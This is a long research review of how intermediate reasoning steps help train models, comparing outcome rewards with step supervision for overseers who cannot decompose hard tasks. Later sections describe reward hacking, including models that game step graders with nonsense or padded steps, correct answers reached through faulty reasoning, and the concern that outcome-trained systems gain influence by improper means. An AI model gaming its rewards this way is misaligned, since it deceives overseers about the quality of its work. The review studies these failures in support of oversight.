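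In simulations, the value of steps varied widely between tasks. One task used simple machines that read a string of 10 symbols, moving between internal states (the steps), and accept or reject the string at the end. The formula predicted that one example with steps would be as useful as about 600 without them, and the measured gain was between 100 and 1,000. Two such machines can accept and reject nearly all the same strings while passing through quite different states. Showing only the first few states gave most of the benefit. For repeated linear thresholds, the predicted gain was about sixfold and the measured gain about fivefold.

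For steps unrelated to the answer, the formula correctly gives the same value as for answers alone. In parity, any wrong set of positions predicts the right answer half the time, so *I* is ln 2, or about 0.69, both for answers alone and for the irrelevant labels above. With the correct binary tree, the closest rival has a single wrong position, such as 7 instead of 8. It produces the same steps and answer whenever those two bits are equal, which is again half the time, so *I* is still 0.69. By this measure, the ideal steps are no better than the useless ones, because the formula reflects only the number of examples needed, not the computation that the tree saves.

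An overseer without a decomposition also cannot use the formula to choose between two proposed sets of steps, because calculating *I* requires the true rule and the steps it produces.

Steps can also do harm, though not when the demonstrations come from a rule in the learner's class. In that case *I*(ε) is never below ε, so the steps cannot increase the number of examples needed. *CoT Information* gives a case in which some rule in the class produces all the right answers but no rule in it can produce the demonstrated steps. Every rule is then equally bad at matching both, so a learner that tries to do so may pick any of them, whereas one that ignores the steps learns normally. This could happen if experts describe their work in a way the model cannot imitate. Dropping the steps solves the problem, but the overseer would first have to notice it.

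### Several sources with the same answers

An overseer who cannot write demonstrations might collect them from many people. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-source framework of Joshi, Vardi and colleagues to this situation. Each source follows its own rule, and all reach the correct answer on every input, but by different steps. Learning from any single source is easy.

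In their first setting, the source of each solution depends on the input, and the learner knows the source. They prove that learning can be infeasible even with only two sources. For linear thresholds, no polynomial-time learner can reliably do better than guessing, assuming either that certain lattice problems take exponential time even on quantum computers or that a particular kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

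An invented example shows how correct steps can become useless to a learner. Two experts sort mushrooms. One compares each mushroom with a list of all the poisonous species and declares it edible if nothing matches. The other uses a list of all the edible species and declares a mushroom poisonous if nothing matches. A learner could learn a lot from either expert's complete notes, because each match identifies a species. But suppose only the first expert's notes on edible mushrooms and the second expert's notes on poisonous ones survive. Every line then reads "no match", so someone who had only the final verdicts could have written the same notes.

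The proof uses the same idea, with a decryption function in place of the mushrooms. The function outputs 1 when a number falls in certain intervals. One source checks the intervals where the output is 1, and the other checks the intervals where it is 0. Each source contributes only on inputs where its steps are all alike.

Knowing the source of each training solution does not help here, because the learner cannot tell which source would have supplied the solution for a new input. If it could predict the source efficiently, it could train one model per source and send each input to the right one. Joshi, Magen and colleagues point out that this prediction may not be easy with real training data. For example, MathInstruct combines 13 collections of worked solutions, and similar questions come with prose derivations in one collection and short computer programs in another.

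Even in the hard case, where a learner may be unable to pick the right answer, it can train one model per source and offer all their solutions as a short list of candidates. With enough data, the list nearly always contains a valid solution. This helps an overseer who can check finished solutions. It may be of very little use to one who cannot, since in the mushroom example one model would label everything edible and the other would label everything poisonous.

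In their second setting, a source chosen at random solves each input, and nobody records which one. The missing record can also make learning infeasible, under the same assumptions. For example, a panel of mushroom experts might share one list of edible species, with each expert starting at a different place and returning to the top after reaching the end. For each entry, they note only "match" or "no match". In one expert's notes, a match on line 7 always means the same species, so a learner can study the species one at a time. When the experts' notes are mixed, an edible mushroom produces one match on a random line and a poisonous one produces none. Again, anyone who knew the verdicts could have written notes with the same pattern. In this construction, even having every expert's notes on every mushroom does not help if the names are missing.

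If the sources' names are available, the learner can avoid this problem by keeping one source's solutions and discarding the rest. With ten sources, it needs about ten times as many solutions in total as it would from a single source, because it uses only a tenth of them. A small set from one source can be enough even when no polynomial number of mixed solutions is. The proof for mixed solutions requires the number of sources to grow slowly with the size of the problem, but Joshi, Magen and colleagues conjecture that the result holds with only two sources.

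Their third result is positive. The learner starts with a large set of inputs with correct answers but no steps. In each round it chooses a small batch and asks for steps, and a single source supplies them for the whole batch. The learner does not choose the source, which can change from round to round in the least helpful way. The method then goes as follows:

1. Fit a rule to the steps in the batch. With probability at least one half, the rule errs on at most a quarter of the inputs, counted by their current weights. If it does worse, try another batch.
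2. Test the rule on all the known answers and give more weight to the inputs it got wrong.
3. Draw the next batch according to the new weights.
4. After the last round, answer new inputs by a weighted vote of all the rules.

This is an application of boosting, a standard way to combine many mediocre predictors into a good one. It works here because every rule predicts the final answer, even if the steps behind it differ. The number of solutions the learner requests in one batch does not depend on how accurate the final result has to be. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of known answers, from 80 for 10,000 answers to 117 for a million, not counting repeated attempts.

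| How the learner gets solutions | Authors known? | Can it learn efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| A random expert solves each case | Yes | Yes, from one expert's solutions |
| A random expert solves each case | No | Not always |
| The expert depends on the case | Yes | Not always, but it can offer a short list of candidates |
| The learner picks the cases, and one expert solves each batch | Yes | Yes, if it also has many correct answers |

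The negative results describe worst cases, and mixed solutions are often less harmful. Joshi, Magen and colleagues show this for a version of parity in which the sources add up the same *k* relevant bits in different orders. The change from one label to the next always reveals a relevant bit, so a learner can find the relevant positions even if some labels are wrong and an adversary picks the order for each example. The learner needs on the order of *k* log *d* examples, compared with log *d* for a fixed order. In their experiments, transformers also learned from mixed orders, with data and training time growing roughly in proportion to *k*. A mixture of methods can therefore be harmless if each method reveals part of a shared structure.

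### Pooling experts with partial methods

When a task is beyond any individual's ability, an overseer would naturally combine experts who can each solve some of the cases. Such experts are less useful than the sources in these theorems, which are right on every input. The first negative result still applies to them, because its learner sees each source only on that source's share of the cases. The positive results mostly do not apply, because an overseer cannot randomly assign cases to experts who can each solve only some of them, and the boosting method requires every expert it consults to solve whatever cases the learner picks.

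The plan can still work if it is easy to tell which expert should handle a case. A company that repairs both lifts and boilers could train a separate model on each team's records and send each new fault to the right model. Choosing the expert is often harder in medicine. A patient with fatigue and joint pain might need a rheumatologist, an endocrinologist or a specialist in infectious diseases, and working out which one may be most of the diagnosis. An overseer with perfect records from all three could still lack the most important part of the decomposition, which is how to choose between them.

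An overseer can take some precautions without knowing the task, such as recording who wrote each solution, having several experts work on the same cases where their abilities overlap, and keeping different styles in separate datasets. If every expert can solve every case, assigning cases at random removes the link between the case and the method.

When the experts' areas are hard to tell apart, the overseer needs another way to choose between the candidate solutions. The boosting method chooses by testing rules against known answers. For many tasks beyond human ability, nobody has those answers, and an overseer who has many of them already has what outcome training requires.

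## Learning theory: when rewarding only the answer finds the steps

An overseer who does not know the steps may still be able to tell whether an answer is right, and can then let the model search for the steps. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a solution, receives a reward if the answer is correct, and becomes more likely to write similar solutions. But it gets no reward until it produces a correct answer. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. The probability of a correct solution is then 1 in 2 to the power 40, or about 1 in 10¹². At a thousand tries per second, the first success would take about 35 years on average.

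The model's initial ability makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of tries for 40 correct steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 trillion |
| 80% | 7,500 |
| 90% | 68 |
| 95% | 8 |

Feedback on each step would also make the search easy. A model that was told after each attempt whether to keep the step would need about two attempts per step, or 80 in total. But whoever gave that feedback would have to know which steps lead to the solution. Rewarding only the answer requires no such knowledge, so it is important to find out what can make good solutions more common than they are in the first row.

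### Rare solutions that the model has already seen

The search is easiest when the training data already contain some solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this case with the parity of 50 bits. The parity depends on all 50 bits, but the model isn't told this, and it is very hard to train a neural network to give the answer directly. A quarter of the training examples contained a running tally of the bits, ending in the answer, and the rest contained only the answer. The researchers first trained a small transformer to imitate these examples, then switched to reinforcement learning.

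After the first stage, the model reproduced the mixture. About a quarter of the time, it wrote out a tally and answered correctly. Otherwise it guessed, and half of those guesses were right, so its overall accuracy was 62.5%. With greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable next token, it never wrote out the tally and did no better than chance, even after about 13 million examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final answer then raised its greedy accuracy to 100% within a few updates, and its solutions grew from one token to 50.

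Imitation alone is enough if the share of long examples in the data, *p*, is more than about a third. The threshold comes from the first two tokens. A tally starts with the first bit, and a bare answer equals the first bit half the time, so the first bit is always the most probable first token, with probability (1 + *p*)/2. After writing it, the model continues with probability 2*p*/(1 + *p*) and stops with probability (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). Continuing is more probable only when *p* is above 1/3. When *p* is 1/4, the model has a 40% probability of continuing and a 60% probability of stopping, so a greedy model stops after one bit.

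Reinforcement learning pushes the share past this threshold. In its simplest form, the model writes many solutions, discards those with wrong answers and trains on the rest. All the long solutions survive, but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long solution double:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = 2 · *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the share starts at a quarter, one round raises it to 40%, which is enough. If it starts at one in a million, it takes 19 rounds to pass one third and 20 to reach one half.

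Learning can take few rounds and still require too many samples to be practical. If the share of long solutions is 1 in 2 to the power 50, the same arithmetic gives only about 50 rounds. But the model would have to write about 10¹⁵ solutions before the first long one appeared, and a round with no long solutions cannot double their share. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that learning is efficient as long as the share falls no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the number of bits. Their guarantee does not cover an exponentially small share, where the model would in practice never sample a long solution.

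The odds double because a guess at parity is right half the time. In general, each round multiplies the odds by the accuracy of long solutions divided by the accuracy of short ones. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to multiply five-digit numbers, a guess had about a one in 10 billion chance of being right, so keeping only the correct solutions would remove nearly all the guesses in one round. If a shortcut were right 90% of the time, the odds would rise by only 11% per round, and a starting share of one in a million would need about 125 rounds. If the shortcut were right more often than the careful method, the same process would make the careful method rarer.

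The proof supports answer-only rewards less than the experiments do. It covers a simplified model made of linear predictors, and its reward accepts a long solution only if every entry in the tally is correct, which is a form of step grading. The evidence that rewarding only the answer is enough comes from the experiments on transformers, where it worked with most of the methods the researchers tried. The simplest method, which keeps correct solutions and does not penalise wrong ones, became unstable when the model sampled its tokens very randomly.

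Including some worked solutions in the data is also not enough. In three runs on seven-digit multiplication, with worked solutions in only 10% of the examples, the model never learned the method during imitation, so reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen.

All this assumes, as Tsilivis and colleagues state, that the training data already contain correct, detailed demonstrations, though perhaps very few. They consider this a natural assumption about internet text, even for the most challenging tasks. It is surely right for school mathematics, since textbooks are full of worked solutions. But if nobody has ever done a task, there are no correct demonstrations of it. In the parity experiment, outcome training greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, which could save an overseer a lot of money, but the method came from the researchers, who supplied the decomposition when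 they wrote the tallies.

One experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained a Llama language model with 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, the model quickly became as accurate as one trained on worked solutions to all the problems. It then kept improving, and its solutions came to look quite different from those in the training set. The researchers think the model was drawing on its earlier training on general text, which is plausible, but they did not trace the new solutions to any particular source.

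### Learning to follow a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that a model can learn a step-by-step method from answer rewards without any demonstrations in its training examples. Their task consists of two separate chains of arrows and a starting point. For example:

A→D, D→F, F→B and E→C, C→H, H→G. Where does the chain through D end?

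The answer is B. The arrows come in an arbitrary order, and the model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It receives a reward if that is the right end, no matter what it wrote on the way. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot reliably give the answer in one step for long chains, so it has to write something before the answer.

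Many different sequences of intermediate steps earn the reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe a model that usually steps backwards, occasionally steps forwards, and almost never changes chains. It wanders within the correct chain and eventually reaches the right end, but it can take arbitrarily many steps to get there. An overseer who saw only its answers could not distinguish this model from one that follows the arrows directly.

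Policy gradient nevertheless leads to the direct method. This is the standard family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, which adjust a model's weights in whatever direction increases the average reward. Suppose each chain has *n* points, and a share *c* of the training examples start within some fixed number of steps from the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that after a training time of order

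*n*²/(*c* · ε²),

every step the model writes follows an arrow forwards with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. The theorem also requires the remaining examples to start far from the end, but experiments suggest that this is unnecessary.

The same training fails without short examples. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

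Suppose that at each step an untrained model moves forwards with probability 40%, moves backwards with probability 20%, and otherwise jumps to some distant point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so it is rewarded half the time. From 40 steps away, the chance of reaching the end without a jump is at most 0.6 to the power 40, or about one in 750 million. Making forward steps slightly more likely therefore has almost no effect on the average reward, which leaves policy gradient with almost no signal. From one step away, the model moves straight to the correct end 40% of the time and is right at least about 70% of the time overall, so a small increase in forward steps clearly raises the average reward. What the model learns from short examples carries over to long ones because the same weights control every step.

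A similar pattern appeared when Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. On problems of complexity 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy when trained only on problems of that complexity and 96.2% when trained on an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15. It still reached 91.6% when the mixture stopped at 10.

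The theorem assumes that, before training, the model is already somewhat more likely to move forwards than backwards. It also assumes that the model can write only the names of points, that its internal representation of each arrow already contains both endpoints, and that the process stops automatically at the end of a chain. These conditions build in someone's knowledge that the solution consists of moving from point to point, which makes the search much smaller. Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed most of these conditions in experiments, including some that started from small random weights, and found that models still learned to follow the chains. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that models can discover the steps, but they cover a very simple task.

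### The conjecture about scratchpads

This result rests on different assumptions about the training examples than a conjecture by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues that may seem to conflict with it. They conjecture that a scratchpad without step demonstrations cannot help a transformer learn tasks of high globality degree, where no small set of input tokens gives any clue to the answer.

If some examples start one step from the end, a model can answer them from the starting point and a single arrow. This signal is weak because most arrows in most examples are irrelevant, but it shrinks no faster than polynomially as the chains grow. The globality degree therefore stays constant, and the conjecture does not rule out learning.

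Now suppose that every example starts at least half a chain from the end, and someone looks at fewer than *n*/2 arrows. There must then be a stage after the starting point where the arrows in both chains are hidden. Swapping the rest of the two chains at that stage would change the answer without changing any visible arrow. No small set of arrows gives a clue, so the conjecture predicts failure, and Ran-Milo and colleagues' negative theorem proves it for their model. (The comparison assumes that the input names each point separately, as in the cycle task. Ran-Milo and colleagues use one token per arrow, so simply counting tokens reveals the whole graph and the globality degree is no longer a useful measure.)

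The starting models differ too. Abbe and colleagues' theorem concerns a transformer with random weights that treats all input positions alike, whereas Ran-Milo and colleagues' model starts with a slight bias toward the right kind of step. The parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues are even further from the conjecture, because their long examples demonstrate the steps. The results are compatible, and together they suggest that answer rewards help little when every case is long and the model starts with no relevant tendencies.

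### What the starting model must already do

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, made this dependence on the starting model precise. Coverage is the extent to which the starting model already produces good solutions. Their coverage coefficient compares the starting model, π₀, with the best model that training could reach, π*:

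*C* = the maximum, over all prompts *x* and responses *y*, of π*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*).

A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the best model always writes the correct 40 steps and the starting model does so once in 1.1 trillion tries, *C* is 1.1 trillion.

Foster and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm must generate at least on the order of *C* responses, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model from its starting point. An algorithm can avoid this only by brute force, such as obtaining rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The bound applies even if the algorithm can adjust the model's weights however it likes and generate responses from the adjusted model. In the proof, there is one good response, and an algorithm without knowledge of that response can either generate responses until the model produces it by chance or search blindly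 through the possible weights.

The overseer can judge far fewer responses than the model generates. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that generates many responses but uses a reward only when a response differs enough from those already judged. The number of rewards it needs does not depend on coverage. This helps when judgements are expensive, for instance when each one takes a laboratory test. But the model still has to generate a good response before anyone can judge it.

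Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, compared outcome rewards and step rewards directly. They studied a simplified language model that has to write one particular response of *N* tokens, with *k* options for each token. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a constant for how clearly the correct tokens stand out, the number of rewards needed to reach an error rate of ε is, in the worst case,

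- *k*ᴺ + 1/ε with outcome rewards
- *Nk* + 1/ε with step rewards.

For 40 tokens with two options each, the first terms are 1.1 trillion and 80, as in the opening example. If the starting model already gives the correct response with probability α, the first term for outcome training is only about 1/α instead of *k*ᴺ. The exponential term therefore applies to cases that the starting model almost never gets right. In a simulation, policy gradient with outcome rewards left the success rate on such cases at zero, while step rewards raised it.

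This result supports step grading less strongly than it appears to, because the step reward in this setup demands a lot of the grader. The reward is positive only if everything written so far matches the beginning of the correct response, so the grader has to recognise every correct beginning, which amounts to knowing the decomposition. The outcome reward is also harsher than most real ones. It requires the whole response to match, whereas a typical checker of mathematics answers accepts any solution with the right result. When many solutions work, the model has a better chance of finding one.

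Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm that avoids the exponential amount of work using outcome rewards alone. The work it requires depends on the coverage coefficient for single steps, which may be only 2 even if the coefficient for a whole solution is 2 to the power 40. The algorithm goes back to unfinished solutions and tries different continuations, learning to make the last step well, then the one before it, and so on. But it works only if a weighted sum of the model's existing features shows how promising each next step is, apart from a shift that is the same for every option. A model with such features already has much of what a decomposition would provide, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu do not assume them.

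### Scoring steps separately or together

A different line of theory suggests that step rewards are hardly needed, even though the total reward for an attempt does not show which steps were good. Jia and colleagues compare recorded attempts that include a reward for each step with ones that include only the total.

Their method is to fit a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. When this rule is used to estimate how well some new way of acting would do, the error is at most of order

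*H*^1.5 · √(*C* · ln(|*R*|/δ) / *m*),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *H* is the number of steps, |*R*| the number of candidate reward rules and *m* the number of recorded attempts. In this formula, *C* measures coverage differently. It is the largest factor by which the new way of acting makes any one combination of situation and action more common than it is in the recordings. Learning from step rewards requires similar coverage, so having only the totals costs at most a polynomial factor in *H*.

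We can learn from totals who is better than whom when the same situations occur in many different combinations, because rating one step too high can't then be offset everywhere by rating others too low. Suppose a bakery records only the quality of its finished loaves. Ten people make dough, ten others bake it, and every dough-maker works with every baker. If the bakery overrates one dough-maker, it can still predict the quality of one pair's loaves correctly by underrating the baker. To do this for all ten of that dough-maker's pairs, it would have to underrate all the bakers, and its predictions for the other nine dough-makers would then be too low.

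Such combinations are seldom possible with language models. Each new token depends on the entire text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never return to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that their measure of coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions, which for the 40-step task again means a factor of about a trillion. Their theorem is therefore most useful for problems such as robot navigation, where different routes lead to the same place.

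In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Jia and colleagues extend the comparison to learners that collect their own data. If a single fixed mixture of situations and actions could adequately cover everything the learner might do, a learner that sees only totals needs at most about *H* times as many attempts as are known to suffice for one that sees step rewards. This bound, too, counts attempts rather than computation. Their general algorithm must solve an optimisation problem every round, and they offer no efficient method for solving it.

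They also prove that learning from only the total reward can take exponentially more attempts than learning from a reward after each decision. In their example, the learner makes only two decisions and knows how each one affects the situation, but has to learn rewards that depend on *d* unknown numbers. With a reward after each decision, on the order of *d*² attempts are enough for a fixed accuracy. With only the total, the number of attempts grows exponentially with *d*, because a structure that is easy to see in the separate rewards is hidden in their sum. The learner has to search for an unknown direction with almost no sign of getting closer. Outcome training can therefore be impractical even for a short task.

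Both papers are about grading steps, because the steps come from recordings or from the learner's own attempts. Neither paper deals with showing the learner a step it would not have taken. Good coverage also means that the recordings already contain good steps or that the learner can already produce them, and an overseer of a very hard task may have neither. The results could justify not paying people to grade each step, but they do not show that a learner can do without a decomposition.

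Jia and colleagues also analyse a common way of turning outcomes into step grades. A model completes the solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and the step's grade is the change in the average success rate. They prove that if the grades are exact, a learner that maximises their sum also maximises its real success rate, whichever model completes the solutions. Grading by the success rate itself, rather than the change, can lead to a worse result. This method requires no knowledge of the steps, but it still faces the search problem. In the 40-step example, a correct first step raises the chance of success from one in 1.1 trillion to one in 550 billion, and detecting that difference would take trillions of completions.

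### Discovered or amplified

Researchers disagree about whether outcome training gives language models new abilities. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite some work that finds genuine improvement and other work that finds mostly sharpening, where the model more often produces solutions it could already produce before training. "Self-found decomposition" can refer to either genuine improvement or sharpening.

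In the parity experiments, the model had already learned a complete method, the running tally, from examples and used it a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning made it use the tally every time. The model learned to prefer these steps without being told to, but it did not have to discover them.

The chain task is less clear-cut. In the numerical example above, the untrained model moves forwards with probability 40%, so it would follow a path of 40 arrows without a mistake about once in 10¹⁶ tries. If training raises that probability to 99.9%, the model follows the whole path 96% of the time. Training amplifies steps the model already tended to take, and this produces a complete solution that the untrained model would practically never have written.

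Test scores alone do not show which of these has happened. In the multiplication experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, the models could already produce correct worked solutions before reinforcement learning when they sampled their tokens at random, roughly as often as such solutions appeared in the data. Their greedy accuracy was still about 0%, so its rise to 100% could be mistaken for the discovery of a new ability. Sampling the starting model many times is a better test, but the result depends on the number of samples. A solution with a one-in-a-million probability is almost certain to appear in 10 million samples but very unlikely to appear in 100.

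The difference matters to an overseer who has to judge the steps afterwards. If training amplified a method from human writing, someone has used it before and could perhaps explain it. But if training combined familiar steps into a new solution, an expert may recognise every step and still be unable to tell whether the solution works.

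## Experiments: steps supplied by designers, by people and by models

The simplest way for experimenters to get steps for training a model is to pick a task that they already know how to split. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, did this to test iterated amplification, a training method for questions that an expert cannot answer but can break into easier ones. The expert puts the easier questions to copies of the model in training and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, so no one has to know the correct answer to a hard question. As the model improves, the expert can use its replies to answer harder questions, and the model learns from those answers in turn.

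### Splits that the designers wrote

One of the five tasks concerns a rule σ that rearranges 64 items. The question is where an item *x* ends up after *k* rearrangements, for *k* up to 63. To find out where *x* is after 12 rearrangements, the expert asks where it is after 6, and then where an item in that position would be after another 6. In symbols,

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)),

with one more rearrangement if the number is odd. The expert can look up the effect of a single rearrangement, so it handles two or three without help. Once the model has learned these, the expert can use its replies to cover four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

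The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though with about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the expert had to split only 6,000 to 24,000 questions, because the rule for splitting is much simpler than the task.

Decompositions also have to meet a weaker condition in amplification than in the theorems. Wies and colleagues' guarantee requires every step to depend on only a few earlier results, but in amplification a split only has to produce a somewhat better answer than the model would give alone. For example, to find the first stop on the shortest route through a network, the expert asks the model for its best guess and gets a second candidate, which may be a random neighbour of the starting point. The expert then asks how far each candidate is from the destination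 and keeps the closer one. Someone could think of this without having an efficient method for finding shortest routes.

But the "expert" in these experiments was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say their results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They expect that people can, partly because organisations often outperform individuals. They give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system, which a planner could split into usefulness, cost and risk, but they did not train a model on it. They also point out that if a task has an external measure of success, nobody needs to propose a split, because an AI system could search for whatever works best. Amplification is therefore most useful for tasks without such a measure, but they did not test it on any.

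Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a more realistic task with human labelers. They cut a novel into passages, summarised each passage, then joined the summaries and summarised those, repeating this until one summary was left. A single GPT-3 model, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, learned to write the summaries at every stage. Labelers either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two from the model, and they judged each summary only against the text it was made from. The labelers therefore didn't need to read whole books. Requiring them to do so would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

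To test the model, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones.

Some of the failures came from splitting the books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A gradual build-up of love or resentment can also disappear, because each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. A labeler who compares each summary only with the text it was written from cannot notice this loss. Errors also accumulated from level to level, so whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries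 of any individual part. Training on the whole tree of summaries worked no better than training on its first branch, which covered only the opening passages of each book.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned split might solve some of these problems. Their experiment is good evidence that a fixed split can save overseers time. It does not test what happens when the task is beyond the overseer's ability, since anyone with enough time can read a novel.

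Labelers in the study could compare two summaries of a single passage in a third of the time it took to write one. After about the first 10,000 demonstrations, further comparisons also improved the model much more than further demonstrations did for the same amount of work.

### Working out the split case by case

A fixed scheme is of little use when every case needs a different plan. Ought proposes building AI systems from subtasks that people understand, and supervising each subtask directly. Its example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those that are irrelevant or badly designed, and combines the rest. If none are left, the reviewer relaxes the question and starts again.

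Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having watched many similar telescopes unfold. It also argues that AI systems trained on outcomes will eventually learn to game whatever measure of success they are given.

Someone still has to find the subtasks. Ought would let the AI system do this, and Christiano and colleagues think a very capable model might take over the job, but the model would first have to learn how to split tasks well. It could learn from examples of good splits, people's grades for its proposals, or the results of using them. Examples require people who can find good splits, and results require a way to score the final work. Grades look like the best option, because a person might recognise a good plan without being able to come up with it. One of the studies below gives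 discouraging evidence on whether people can do this.

Critics of process supervision also object that each written step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody supervises. A model asked to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars might write that it will first list the existing technical approaches. A grader can approve that line without learning anything about how the model arrived at it. Rewarding approved lines also teaches the model to write whatever graders approve of, including steps that look better than they are.

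In one version of process supervision, the model thinks in isolation, with its reasoning hidden, and people grade each action it proposes before anyone carries it out. Training never rewards the model for what happens afterwards, so it would not reinforce gaining money or influence by improper means, even if this improved the model's results. This is a safety advantage, though it would not stop a model that had acquired harmful aims in some other way. The method could also greatly reduce performance, because on a task beyond human ability graders often can't see where a proposed step leads.

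### Grades for steps the model wrote

The benefits of supervising steps are easiest to see in the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues compared a model that imitated human solutions with one that learned only from whether its final answers were correct, apart from five worked examples in its prompt:

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
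| Rewarding correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |

Outcome training and imitation produced almost equally good final answers, although outcome training used only a few tokens of human input per question and imitation used hundreds. But the outcome-trained model more often reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In one solution, it correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

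The researchers also trained a reward model, which scores solutions, using only labels for whether the final answer was right. Its judgements agreed with human step grades 85% of the time, but with the labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they used this reward model in training, the share of correct answers with a faulty step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, where wrong steps are more likely to produce a good-looking result.

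Lightman and colleagues found that step grading improved final answers too. They generated many solutions to each problem and had a reward model choose one. A reward model trained on human step grades chose a correct solution for 78% of a sample from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. One trained on outcomes did significantly worse, and the gap grew with the number of solutions to choose from. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but added that nobody knew whether the result would extend beyond mathematics.

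The two studies are hard to compare. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels, and either difference could explain the larger benefit they found. They also used the grades only to choose among finished solutions. A model trained to maximise its grades is much more likely to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Rewards for answers, and graders trained on answers

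*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes outcome training on a large scale. To train a model called R1-Zero, the developers had it write 16 solutions to each question. Each solution earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags, whatever that reasoning said. The training method then compared each reward *r*ᵢ with the others for the same question:

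*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes solutions with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. If all 16 follow the format and 4 are correct, *A*ᵢ is about 1.73 for each correct solution and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

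R1-Zero started from a model that already solved some hard problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, during which it wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its solutions became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. The developers chose not to train it on human reasoning first, because they thought human patterns might limit what it could find.

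R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, the developers first collected thousands of examples of more conversational, human-like reasoning. They later rewarded the model for keeping to one language. This reward made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

DeepSeek-R1's developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, either for steps or for outcomes. They had found that large-scale training leads to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, and that retraining the reward models is expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* also records an early attempt at step rewards that failed. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether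 an intermediate step was correct. An overseer who does not know the steps would face the same two difficulties, which the developers met on problems that people can solve. However, this was an engineering decision, not a controlled comparison of the two methods.

Other researchers have seen similar failures. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes small models that learned to get high scores from a step grader by writing nonsense or adding unnecessary steps, and reports that limiting the step rewards reduced the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) still advises against using learned step grades as the main reward. *PRPO* (2026) reports that training on step rewards alone can collapse, and combines them with outcome rewards to prevent this. If step grades work only alongside reliable outcome rewards, they are little help to an overseer who cannot score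 the outcome.

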